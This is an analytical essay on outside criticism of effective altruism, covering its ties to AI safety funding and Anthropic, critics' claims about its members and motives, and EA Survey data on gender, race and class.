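# Outside Criticism of Effective Altruism: Claims About Its Members and Motives, and Their Effect on AI Safety Advocacy

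## The movement, its link to AI safety, and its outside critics

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to decide how to help others most, and then act on their conclusions. It got its name in Oxford in 2011, and for some years outsiders knew it mainly for malaria nets and for graduates who gave away a tenth of their pay. Its donors also funded much of the early work on AI safety, which is research and advocacy meant to prevent severe harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. As AI grew more powerful, the safety work drew more attention than the malaria nets. Feminist philosophers, socialists, technology investors and, by September 2026, Trump administration officials had all attacked the movement. Much of their criticism is about who its members are, whom they shut out and what they really want, more than about its ideas.

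### What effective altruists do

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the movement's founders, defines effective altruism in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as both an intellectual and a practical project. The intellectual project is to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and the practical project is to use the findings. He provisionally takes "good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's wellbeing counting equally.

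MacAskill deliberately left any duty to sacrifice out of his definition of effective altruism, partly because 80 per cent of the movement's leaders opposed including one when asked in 2015. Under that definition, someone who carefully gives away 1 per cent of their income is taking part. Critics who attack a creed of self-denial are therefore attacking something the definition does not contain, but their criticism has some basis in how members see the movement. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 members, open to anyone, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent as an opportunity.

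The sense of duty comes from a well-known argument by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. In 1972 he asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond where a child is drowning. Singer argued that anyone ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that people in rich countries have the same reason to give to people dying far away. Levov (2026), in *Getting Good*, calls the story a turning point for many young effective altruists. When Levov heard it at a talk, his own first reaction was to ask why he should pay for a stranger with whom he had no connection, an objection many critics still hold.

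Singer's argument leaves open where to give. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld set up GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to find the health programmes that do the most good per dollar. In 2009 Toby Ord, MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income for life. It had 64 members after a year, according to *History of effective altruism*. Giving What We Can's *We’re a global community giving part of our income* now lists 11,207. A sister project, 80,000 Hours, launched in 2011 to give career advice.

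Later that year the two Oxford groups needed a shared legal parent, and seventeen people voted on its name. MacAskill's *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* lists some of the rejected names, including "Rational Altruist Community" and "Effective Utilitarian Community". The winning name, "Centre for Effective Altruism", was supposed to appear on legal papers but not in public.

The movement's career advice led to the practice that outsiders found strangest, earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job, often in finance, to donate much of the income. Its most famous practitioner was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, recounts how his fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation.

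Members choose causes by asking how big a problem is, how much an extra person or dollar could do about it, and how neglected it is. The movement's own introduction, *What is effective altruism?*, explains the main choices through comparisons. Bed nets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend over $1 million to save one. Americans give about $5 billion a year to pet shelters and $97 million to advocacy against factory farming, although roughly 1,400 times as many animals pass through factory farms as through shelters. The US government spends about $8 billion a year on preventing pandemics and has spent around $280 billion a year on counterterrorism. Members chose AI by the same kind of comparison. A couple of hundred researchers were working on how to keep advanced systems true to human values, while tens of thousands were making the systems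 more powerful.

### How AI became a leading cause

That comparison dates from about 2022, but the concern about AI is older. Much of it came from the rationalist community, a network centred on the website LessWrong whose members try to reason better. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, traces the community to a blog called Overcoming Bias, begun around 2006. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was warning about powerful AI before the Oxford groups existed, and used the phrase "effective altruist" in 2007, four years before the vote.

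The philosophers came to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. This view is closely related to Singer's pond argument. If a person's interests count equally wherever they live, it is hard to see why they should count for less because the person will be born in 2300. Far more people may live in the future than live now, so an event that ended human history, or ruined it for good, would do more harm than almost anything else. Longtermists saw AI escaping human control as such an event.

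People who reject longtermism can still prioritize AI safety if they expect the danger soon. 80,000 Hours' *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) is based on the view that companies could plausibly build AGI, meaning AI about as capable as people across the board, within a decade. On that timeline, most of the people at risk are already alive. Even a successful argument against longtermism would therefore not be enough to refute the case for working on AI safety.

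Funding turned the concern into a field. The movement's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) claims credit for having "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015. Funders tend to overstate their own achievements, but the movement's opponents give Coefficient Giving at least as much credit. Its grants for technical safety research rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

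MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, is the clearest example of how a grant can help create a workforce. In 2019 it was a side project run by some students connected with Stanford, and the funder gave it $250,000. The first cohort had five fellows. MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, including some on the safety staff of the biggest companies and in government institutes.

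Smaller funders have grown out of the same network. *AI safety funder bulletin* lists one that began in 2017 as a Centre for Effective Altruism project and another that trained people for four years before it started making grants in 2026.

Policy work developed in a similar way. In 2023 Politico reported on a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) emphasized that many of these people held several roles and had links to more than one influence group.

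The movement has financial and personal ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then ran Open Philanthropy, now works at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) describes her brother Dario, the chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it.

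Anthropic's IPO in November 2026, at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, may reverse the flow of money. The seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company's filing describes the promise as voluntary and revocable. The founders have not committed the money to EA causes in particular.

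Torres (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization". Time magazine found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, but neither Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, and the movement has no leader who could say whether Anthropic belongs to it. The grants, jobs and marriages on record show that the company and the movement are close, but not that anyone in the movement directs the company.

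### Effective altruism, the rationalists and the AI safety field

Critics often treat effective altruism, the rationalist community and AI safety research as one thing. Rao does so openly, relabelling the whole rationalist community "the EA formation". The groups share members, but belonging to one does not imply belonging to another. A rationalist may post on LessWrong for years and never donate money, and an effective altruist may spend a career getting hens out of cages and have no opinion about AI. Many AI safety researchers came from computer science or national security and have no interest in either of the other groups.

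The boundary between effective altruism and AI safety is also shifting. MacAskill's *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* treats AI safety as a separate movement whose rise leads some people to see effective altruism as a relic. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, written from inside effective altruism, criticizes people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, suspects that some newly rich Anthropic employees are believers "hiding in plain sight". We can't tell whether that is true from the fact that someone has dropped the label, since they might have changed their mind or noticed that the name became a liability after FTX.

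Effective altruists also disagree with one another about AI. Olvera (2026), a member of the movement, writes in a reply titled *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* that many members, including some who work on AI safety, do not expect AI to kill everyone.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told eNCA's readers that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. For 2025, "much more" looks wrong, or at best unproven. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis counted about $840 million in grants from Coefficient Giving that year, of which nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. GiveWell committed $418 million in the same year, but some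 of that was Coefficient Giving's money, so the two organizations' figures can't simply be added.

The claim is probably right for 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes the increase from $175 million as a one-off surge. Ordinary pledgers never shifted towards AI as much as the big funder did. Giving What We Can reports that 48 per cent of their 2025 donations went to global health and wellbeing and 14 per cent to reducing global catastrophic risks of every kind.

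### Who the critics are

Academic philosophers were among the first outside critics, and they mostly object to the movement's method. They argue that adding up measurable benefits leaves out justice, personal obligation and political change that no trial can measure. Feminist and anti-colonial writers also argue that wealthy, distant donors decide what counts as good and overlook local groups who know better. Carol J. Adams, Alice Crary and Lori Gruen gathered many of these objections in the essay collection *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023).

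AI ethics researchers, who study the harms of present systems, object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from companies' responsibility now. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) make this argument for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, though they insist that they also take long-term risks seriously. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru goes further and, with the philosopher Émile Torres, groups effective altruism with other ideologies that they say share its roots and aims. They call the group TESCREAL, an acronym of the ideologies' names.

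An old complaint on the socialist left was that giving to charity ignores solidarity and political organising. Davis makes a newer complaint in Jacobin. He grants that bed nets are a good use of money, but objects that the movement now spends most of its money on people like its own members.

Technology investors who want faster AI object to the movement because they expect its warnings to bring regulation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who also advises President Trump, calls the groups involved a "Doomer Industrial Complex", using a hostile label for people who think AI may cause human extinction. The Trump administration shares this objection and also argues that caution would let China win the AI race. It dislikes impartial concern itself, too. In a memo, the White House accused effective altruists of preferring to save "shrimp over families", and Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism*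 develops the same criticism, starting with the reader's own daughter.

These critics disagree about what the movement is doing wrong. Sacks thinks it wants to hobble the AI industry, while Williams (2026) argues nearly the opposite in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*. Each can point to real members, since some work at AI companies and others campaign to restrain them, but neither can fairly attribute one plan to the whole movement.

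Some leading critics of effective altruism used to belong to the movement. Torres once held longtermist views and worked among researchers on existential risk. When a colleague called effective altruism "the devil" in 2019, Torres strongly disagreed, but came to agree within months and now describes it as a dangerous cult. Former members know things that an outside critic cannot, but they may also hold a grudge, and both affect how much weight their testimony deserves.

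### Composition, exclusion and motive

A *composition claim* is a factual claim about the members' characteristics, such as gender, race, class or politics. Davis makes one when he describes a "self-selecting, insular subculture based around the tech industry", and a good survey could test most of that description.

An *exclusion claim* is a claim that the movement's culture or practices keep some groups out or drive them away. Some women in the San Francisco Bay Area have described a culture of sexual misconduct among some participants, and a critic who concludes that this culture pushes women out is making an exclusion claim. A lopsided membership does not prove such a claim, because it could also result from where the founders recruited, which at first was largely their own circle at Oxford.

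A *motive claim* is a claim that members act from something other than the wish to do good, such as status, money, power or ideology. Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, from April 2024, makes one in its title, which accuses the movement of drawing people in with global poverty and then giving them AI doom. Nobody disputes that many members' priorities shifted, but "bait" implies that somebody intended the shift and hid it, and showing that requires evidence about what the leaders planned. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom a reporter met at the movement's New York conference in October 2026, said he had found the turn to AI "a little bit off-putting" at first and later decided he had been wrong. He is only one person, and he was at a conference for committed members, but he describes changing his mind, and a critic who says "bait-and-switch" has to show why his account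 should be read differently.

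## What follows from who the members are: the arguments and replies

In September 2015 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan reviewed MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better* for the London Review of Books. Her review, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, described effective altruism as "a rather homogenous movement of middle-class white men", and later critics quoted the line. Even if she was exactly right, middle-class white men can still be right about malaria, so a critic who wants to turn the description into a criticism needs a further premise that connects who the members are to something they do badly.

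The quick reply to any argument from such a premise is that it commits the genetic fallacy, rejecting a belief only because of where it came from or who holds it. Some of the arguments below commit this fallacy, but the better ones don't. Not every member dismissed Srinivasan's criticism. A member who opened a *Thread for discussing critical review of Doing Good Better* on the movement's forum called her review some of the most thoughtful outside criticism in some time, and noted that she had talked at length with MacAskill before publishing it.

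### Blind spots

The argument that a narrow group ranks causes badly needs four premises:

1. Members have similar backgrounds and training.
2. People with similar backgrounds tend to notice the same things and miss the same things.
3. Ranking causes takes judgments that no trial or dataset can settle, so whatever members miss will affect the ranking.
4. The movement lacks people or procedures that would catch the omissions.

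If all four hold, the movement probably ranks causes worse than a more varied group would with the same information.

Surveys can test premise 1. Premise 3 is easiest to see in the way members compare options. To find the expected value of an action *a*, they list the ways the world might go, judge how good each would be, multiply by its probability given the action, and add up the results:

$$EV(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,V(w)$$

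Critics of longtermism usually attack the values or the probabilities in its calculations. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, by a philosopher who gives to GiveWell's charities but has argued against longtermism, points to the earlier step of listing the possible futures. A future that nobody thinks of is left out of the calculation, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. The futures that longtermists discuss most came from a few prominent or loud people, or from science fiction, and people with a similar outlook will probably imagine similar futures. This is a real weakness even if everyone involved is sincere.

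Srinivasan also thought the errors favoured the members' own field. The movement held its 2015 conference at Google's headquarters in California, where talk of AI and other threats to humanity dominated much of the programme. The longtermist calculation included 10<sup>52</sup> possible future people, so even a minuscule cut in the chance of extinction counted for more than saving a billion people alive today. People who worked with computers had concluded that the most important problem in the world was about computers, and she suspected that they had used the model to tell themselves what they wanted to hear.

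The suspicion was reasonable, but a shared background can also help a group notice something early. Programmers may well overrate the importance of programming, and they are also likely to be among the first to see what a new kind of program could do. Eleven years later, their interest in AI looks much less parochial than it did. An observer who knew that many members came from technology could have predicted that they would think about AI a great deal, but could not have judged from that alone whether they were wrong.

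Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp make the most careful case for premise 2 in *Democratising Risk* (2024). They argue that one "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. This approach combines transhumanism (the view that moving beyond human biology has value), total utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of wellbeing) and a strong form of longtermism. Few people hold even one of these views. In a survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 per cent were male.

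Cremer and Kemp concede that a view's rarity has no bearing on whether it is true, but they object to relying on a single rare view when nobody knows which moral theory is right. They cite Hong and Page on the benefits of variety, who showed mathematically and in simulations that a varied group of problem-solvers can beat a more uniform group whose members are individually better. But that result concerns variety in how people approach a problem, and gender, race and class are at best a rough guide to that. Ten white men trained as farmers, actuaries and anthropologists might approach a problem in more varied ways than a mixed group who all took the same economics degree. A critic who relies on membership surveys still has to show that the members think alike.

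The best concrete example of a blind spot comes from the 2023 essay collection edited by Adams, Crary and Gruen. Two contributors, Brenda Sanders and Simone de Lima, write about campaigns that promote meat substitutes through supermarkets and fast-food chains. In low-income communities of colour in the United States, and outside the cities in Brazil, the substitutes cost too much and the shops that sell them are too far away, as someone who lived there would have known. The philosopher who reviewed the collection accepts this point but rejects the stronger claim, which some contributors hint at, that belonging to a community makes evidence of results less necessary. Such evidence is still needed because social causes are hard to see even for the people they harm.

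In a review that shares the book's title, *The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does*, Daniel Weltman finds the same chapter by Sanders harder to use. Sanders argues that only people who know how activism works in Black communities can judge her work, but she doesn't make clear how effective she thinks it is. She might be rejecting the idea of ranking charities by results, or she might only think that the rankers got her results wrong. Effective altruists should want to hear the second complaint. Weltman also points out that eleven of the seventeen chapters focus on or start from animal ethics, and that the book doesn't discuss the movement's aid to people alive now. Its examples are therefore weak evidence about malaria nets or AI.

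Cremer's own experience bears on premise 4. Cremer and Kemp (2021) first posted their paper when Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, close to the movement's centre. Cremer's post *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* recounts that the paper went through 28 versions and more than twenty reviewers. Some senior scholars tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared that it would offend funders. Cremer did not know whether the fear was justified. MacAskill replied under the post with an offer to fund more criticism, and people who made grants wrote that the paper would not count against Cremer and Kemp. Those replies are reassuring about the funders' intentions but do less to defend the procedure, because criticism is lost whenever fear keeps a scholar quiet, even if the fear is mistaken.

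### Standing to decide

The second argument is that a group could lack the right to decide for other people even if it had no blind spots and chose correctly. People who bear a risk should have a say in whether to take it, and threats to humanity fall on everyone. Cremer and Kemp say that the people who advise governments about these threats are a small group, based mostly in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area and funded disproportionately by the very rich. They conclude that policies to reduce the risks should go before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

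One answer is that scholars only write papers. Cremer and Kemp reply that the UN Secretary-General adopted the term "existential risks" in a report on his plans, that Boris Johnson cited Toby Ord while prime minister, and that a dedicated think-tank has passed researchers' advice to the British government. Expertise can't settle some of the choices involved, because they depend on values. For example, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a system in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilisation. Someone might accept all of Bostrom's facts and still choose to live with the danger rather than wear the tag.

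It isn't clear, though, that membership matters to this argument. If the donors matched the world's population in sex, race, income and nationality but were still unelected, then on Cremer and Kemp's principle they would have no more right to set policy for everyone else than the present donors have. An unrepresentative panel of experts that answered to an elected parliament would have a better claim. Standing comes from authorisation and accountability, and recruiting more varied researchers provides neither. Cremer and Kemp recommend both more varied researchers and public assemblies, but the argument from standing supports only the assemblies.

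The argument also applies unevenly across the movement. Someone who gives a tenth of their salary for bed nets isn't ruling anybody. A large funder has more power over others. In *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, Alice Crary (2021) describes how animal advocacy ratings groups guided by effective altruism raise up some organisations and partly defund others, and how some organisations change their missions to fit the ratings. Even a gift can be paternalistic. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* grants that effective altruists spend far more on measuring what makes people's lives go well than on asking them what they want. One exception is GiveDirectly, a charity that GiveWell long championed, which gives poor families in East Africa cash to spend as they like.

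A commenter under Cremer's post raised the harder problem that future people can't sit in an assembly. If everyone affected should have a say, a vote among the living leaves out most of the people longtermists worry about. Cremer and Kemp's partial answer is that voters dislike catastrophes that could kill them, so a democracy should guard against at least the nearer dangers. This answer covers extinction this century fairly well, but not harm that would arrive after today's voters are dead.

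### A method that suits the privileged

Srinivasan and Crary both argue that effective altruists' method appeals to well-off people because it leaves alone the political structures that made them well off. The method relies on controlled trials and on units such as the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which is one year of life in full health. In an example Srinivasan takes from MacAskill, drugs that raise a 40-year-old AIDS patient's quality of life from 50 to 90 per cent for five years, and then add five more years at 90 per cent, are worth (0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs. Curing a blind 20-year-old, whose quality of life would rise from 40 to 100 per cent for fifty years, is worth 30 QALYs. The calculation does not account for why the AIDS patient had no drugs.

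Effects that show up quickly in a trial are easier to count than those of a labour movement or a land reform, so a donor who relies on measured effects will tend to fund programmes whose results a trial can quickly show. Crary calls this part of the argument the institutional critique. Her example is Animal Charity Evaluators, which gave nine groups one of its two highest ratings for 2019. Eight of them worked on farmed animals, and six of those eight mainly sought better conditions within industrial farming. The evaluator explained that it was more confident in its estimates of short-term welfare gains than in those of long-term change to the system.

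The two philosophers disagree about whether effective altruists could fix this. Srinivasan sees no reason in principle why they couldn't support political change, or even an anti-capitalist revolution if it would do the most good. MacAskill had already estimated the expected value of an Oxford student's run for Parliament at £8 million, based partly on one-in-thirty odds that a politically ambitious student on her course would become an MP. Srinivasan doubts that anyone could make the same calculation for a revolutionary, because it would require estimating the probability and value of a society unlike any that exists.

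Crary thinks the fault lies deeper, in effective altruists' attempt to judge from no particular point of view. Drawing on the Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, she argues that some values are visible only to people with the right sensitivity to a situation. Political movements try to change what a society counts as fair, so judging them requires the engagement that effective altruists set aside. In her view, new members from other backgrounds wouldn't help, because the method excludes what they might have learned from feminist or anti-colonial thought. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, extended her attack to longtermism, and Crary (2024), in *Debate about Effective Altruism*, argued that people should abandon the movement. *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), a post on the widely read philosophy blog Leiter Reports, sides with Crary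 but identifies the institutional critique as decisive, rather than this deeper argument.

Crary's objection, if right, would apply equally to a movement made up entirely of poor women who used the same method, so no survey of members could support or undermine it. She also grants that many members are sincerely dedicated, so her charge of "moral corruption" is about the movement's relationship to capitalism and doesn't require bad motives.

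The best-known reply to the philosophical critics is Jeff McMahan's *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (2016). McMahan, who held a chair in moral philosophy at Oxford, had helped answer the same complaint before. In the late 1990s Martha Nussbaum accused the philosopher Peter Unger, who had argued that affluent people should give away most of their wealth, of ignoring institutions, and McMahan helped Unger write his answer. McMahan argues mainly that an individual is "neither a community nor a state" and has to choose in the light of what other people will actually do. Some people can work on institutions while others relieve suffering now. He writes that condemning the second group is like condemning a doctor who treats the victims of a war for not working to end war.

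The comparison defends an individual donor better than it defends a fund that moves hundreds of millions of dollars and could pay for both kinds of work. It also assumes that the doctor isn't prolonging the war. Some economists dispute this assumption in the case of aid, and McMahan takes them much more seriously than he takes the philosophers. Angus Deaton and others have argued that foreign charities can undermine states that might have done the job better, and can help dictators stay in power by easing discontent. These claims are about the effects of aid, so they would be just as worrying if every donor were poor.

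McMahan also accuses the philosophical critics of arguing ad hominem, or attacking the person instead of the argument. He has a fair case against their mockery, but he doesn't keep to his own standard. He promises early on not to speculate about the critics' psychology, but near the end he infers a motive from their style, calling their tone "suggestive of bad faith".

The institutional critique is particularly hard for longtermists to answer because they can't dismiss radical political change just for being unlikely to succeed. They already accept tiny probabilities when the stakes are large enough. They could object that revolutions often go horribly wrong, but a very long future could too. *Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* makes this comparison and concludes that reformers and revolutionaries may both be assigning reasonable probabilities, given how little anyone knows.

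Critics also claim that rich people took up the method because it suits them, and this may well be true. It would explain the method's popularity, but it would count against the method only if rich people would have taken it up whether or not it worked. Finding that out requires looking at how well the method works.

### Ordinary families

Conservatives make a parallel argument about a different harm. The White House's line about shrimp and Compact's essay both describe an elite that has lost touch with what most parents know, that you owe more to your own children than to strangers. In both versions, the members' unusual lives have made them bad judges of what matters.

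Progressive critics share some of these views. Srinivasan writes that you should stay with a grieving friend because "it's your friend that is in distress", whatever good you could do elsewhere. In the 2023 collection, Carol J. Adams defends Peter Singer's decision to pay for his mother's care when she had Alzheimer's disease and faults him for later doubting it. Both groups of critics believe that attachments to particular people are a source of moral knowledge, and that members mistake the outlook of a small class for a neutral one.

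Critics disagree about whose judgment is better than the members'. Many progressive critics would listen to the oppressed, and conservatives would listen to ordinary families. The first approach would send more money to activists in the global South, while the second would keep more of it at home. Both groups argue that the members are unrepresentative. That is a reason to suspect the members have made an error, but it doesn't show in which direction, so it can't settle which group is right.

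In a review of a book by Singer, the philosopher John Gray repeatedly appealed to what most people think about morality. McMahan answers that slave drivers also acted in line with majority opinion, and that the public ridiculed abolitionists and campaigners for women's suffrage. These examples show that a majority can be wrong, but not that effective altruists resemble the abolitionists, since many other minorities have deserved the ridicule they received.

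*Review of The Good It Promises, The Harm It Does* gives a better reply, which allows people to care far more about their families than about strangers. Even then, a benefit to strangers can outweigh a benefit to family if it is large enough. At £800 a week, five years in a British nursing home cost about £200,000, enough on effective altruists' estimates to prevent the deaths of fifty children. Someone can love their mother much more than a stranger's child and still hesitate to put her care ahead of fifty children's lives. On this view, the dispute is about how much extra weight family deserves, and few parents or effective altruists have a specific figure in mind.

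### When facts about a speaker are evidence

Suppose a doctor who recommends a drug turns out to be paid by its manufacturer. If the patient has only the doctor's word, the payment is an excellent reason to trust the recommendation less. The payment matters much less if the doctor hands over the complete trial data, because the patient can have someone else check them. It would still matter to a patient who wondered why nobody had tested a cheaper drug.

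Claims by effective altruists differ in the same way. Anyone can check the calculation that gives a cured blind man 30 QALYs, and rejecting it because a white man at Oxford did it would be the genetic fallacy. Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century is closer to testimony. Cremer and Kemp point out that nobody has a clear way to check its accuracy, so a reader has to rely partly on Ord's judgment, and facts about his record, circle and funding become relevant. Membership is also legitimate evidence about how a group chooses its topics. Every paper the group publishes might be sound while it ignores a whole subject because no member cared about it, and reading the papers more carefully wouldn't reveal the gap.

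Cremer asked readers to judge the paper's arguments and ignore who had made them. This request is consistent with Cremer's having just drawn attention to who does the research on existential risk, because the paper gave reasons that readers could inspect, while its complaint was about unchecked estimates and who gets to decide.

Motive claims need one more step, and Bayes' rule shows what it is. Suppose an AI researcher publicly warns that AI could kill everyone, and a critic proposes that the researcher is after money or status. Say that a sincere person in that position would issue the warning with probability 0.8, and a self-interested person with probability 0.6. The rule is to multiply the odds before the warning by the ratio of those two probabilities:

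$$\frac{P(\text{sincere} \mid \text{warning})}{P(\text{self-interested} \mid \text{warning})} = \frac{P(\text{sincere})}{P(\text{self-interested})} \times \frac{0.8}{0.6}$$

The warning therefore shifts the odds by a ratio of 4 to 3 in favour of sincerity. An observer who began at even odds should now put the probability that the researcher is sincere at about 57 per cent, and one who began at 25 per cent should move to about 31, so neither has learned much. A critic who shows that a selfish person would also benefit from giving the warning has explained why the ratio is close to one, and such a ratio is a reason not to infer any motive from the warning.

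To support the motive claim, the critic needs conduct that is much more likely from a selfish person than from a sincere one. Suppose the researcher also lobbies for an exemption that benefits only their own employer, and that a sincere person would do so with probability 0.1 and a self-interested one with probability 0.5. The lobbying then shifts the odds by 5 to 1 towards self-interest. If the two acts are independent once the motive is fixed, an observer who began at even odds ends at about 21 per cent for sincerity, and nearly all of the change comes from the lobbying.

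Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question. If self-interested people would issue the warning with probability 0.6 whether or not the danger was real, then a warning from one of them is not evidence of either danger or safety. A listener who learns that the researcher was selfish should return to their earlier probability of danger, and then look at the researcher's arguments.

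## Surveys of gender, race, class and politics among members

Srinivasan called effective altruists "middle-class white men". Most of the evidence on their class, race and gender comes from the EA Survey, a voluntary online questionnaire that the research group Rethink Priorities now runs about every two years. In 2024, 68.8 per cent of respondents were men and 75 per cent were white. If race and gender are unrelated among respondents, about 52 per cent were white men, so Srinivasan's description fits at most about half of them, depending on their class.

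### Who answers the EA Survey

Anyone who considers themselves an effective altruist can fill in the survey, however loose their connection to the movement. Organisations in the movement share the link. In 2024, 29.4 per cent of respondents reached it through an email sent to them directly, 18.5 per cent through 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent through Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists. The 2,078 respondents that year had an average age of 32.4, about five years higher than in 2014. The 2024 results are still the latest on demographics, and Rethink Priorities planned the next full survey for 2026.

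| Wave | Men | Women | Respondents who gave their gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 75.9% | 22.5% | 863 |
| 2015 | 73.8% | 24.2% | 1,911 |
| 2017 | 71.8% | 26.1% | 1,160 |
| 2018 | 67.9% | 29.8% | 2,651 |
| 2019 | 70.2% | 27.5% | 2,111 |
| 2020 | 70.5% | 26.5% | 1,621 |
| 2022 | 66.2% | 29.3% | 3,245 |
| 2024 | 68.8% | 26.3% | 1,916 |

The remaining respondents, 4.9 per cent in 2024, were non-binary or described their gender in another way. The share of men fell mostly before 2018 and has since fluctuated between 66 and 71 per cent.

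It is tempting to read the latest rise as a sign that women left after the FTX scandal. A test of two proportions shows how surprising the rise would be if nothing had changed. It divides the gap between the two waves by the gap that random sampling would typically produce. Pooling the waves gives 67.2 per cent men, so

$$z = \frac{0.688 - 0.662}{\sqrt{0.672 \times 0.328 \times \left(\frac{1}{3245} + \frac{1}{1916}\right)}} \approx 1.9$$

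By convention, a result is significant when *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so the rise is not quite significant. But the share of women fell by three points, and the same test gives a *z* of about 2.3 in size, which is significant. Someone could therefore report a change or deny one by choosing which test to cite.

The larger problem is that both tests assume random samples, and Rethink Priorities can't draw one because nobody has a list of effective altruists. If a pollster's sample of Americans contains too many men, the pollster can give the women's answers more weight, because the census shows what share of the population is female. There is no census of effective altruists, so nobody knows what weights to use. If the movement were 60 per cent men, and men were one and a half times as likely as everyone else to fill in the survey, the sample would be 69 per cent men, almost exactly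 the 2024 figure. Collecting ten times as many responses wouldn't correct this.

A change in who shares the survey link can also look like a change in the movement. The number of people who gave their gender fell by 41 per cent between 2022 and 2024, so the mix of respondents could easily have shifted. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 87.8 per cent of Astral Codex Ten's readers were male in the blog's own 2025 survey. If the readers the blog sent to the 2024 EA Survey were equally male, then men made up about 65.5 per cent of the other respondents, slightly less than in the whole 2022 sample. The blog's readers could therefore account for the entire rise in the share of men, if few of them had taken part in 2022. This doesn't prove that nothing changed, because the 2022 figure would also fall if that year's Astral Codex Ten readers were excluded.

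The survey reaches committed members best. Rethink Priorities checked how many people in groups of known size, such as the staff of 80,000 Hours, had taken part, and estimated from this that the survey reached about 40 per cent of highly engaged members in 2019 and 35 per cent in 2020. It has no comparable estimate for less engaged members, such as people who read a book and set up a monthly donation. Other samples have been less male. Women and non-binary people made up between 32 and 40 per cent of those registered for events run by the Centre for Effective Altruism in the year and a half to mid-2021. Those events attracted younger people and more students, so they aren't a representative sample either. Men seem to be a clear majority of the movement, probably between 60 and 70 per cent.

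### Race, class and politics

The share of respondents who were white fell from 88.5 per cent in 2017 to 75 per cent in 2024. In 2024, 10.3 per cent were Asian. Comparing these figures with the American population would be misleading, because only 34.4 per cent of respondents live in the United States. Another 13.5 per cent live in Britain and 32 per cent elsewhere in Europe, where respondents are overwhelmingly white.

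The gap between rich and poor countries is much larger. About 7 per cent of respondents lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those lived in Brazil, India, China or the Philippines. People who receive the bed nets that the movement funds are nearly absent from its membership. Cremer and Kemp's argument that people should have a say in decisions that affect them applies more strongly to this gap than to the number of white Americans.

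Class is the part of Srinivasan's description with the least direct evidence. Rethink Priorities last asked about income in 2020. That year it also asked about financial or employment instability in childhood, and few respondents reported any. The researchers think members come from strikingly privileged backgrounds, but consider the childhood question a poor measure of class.

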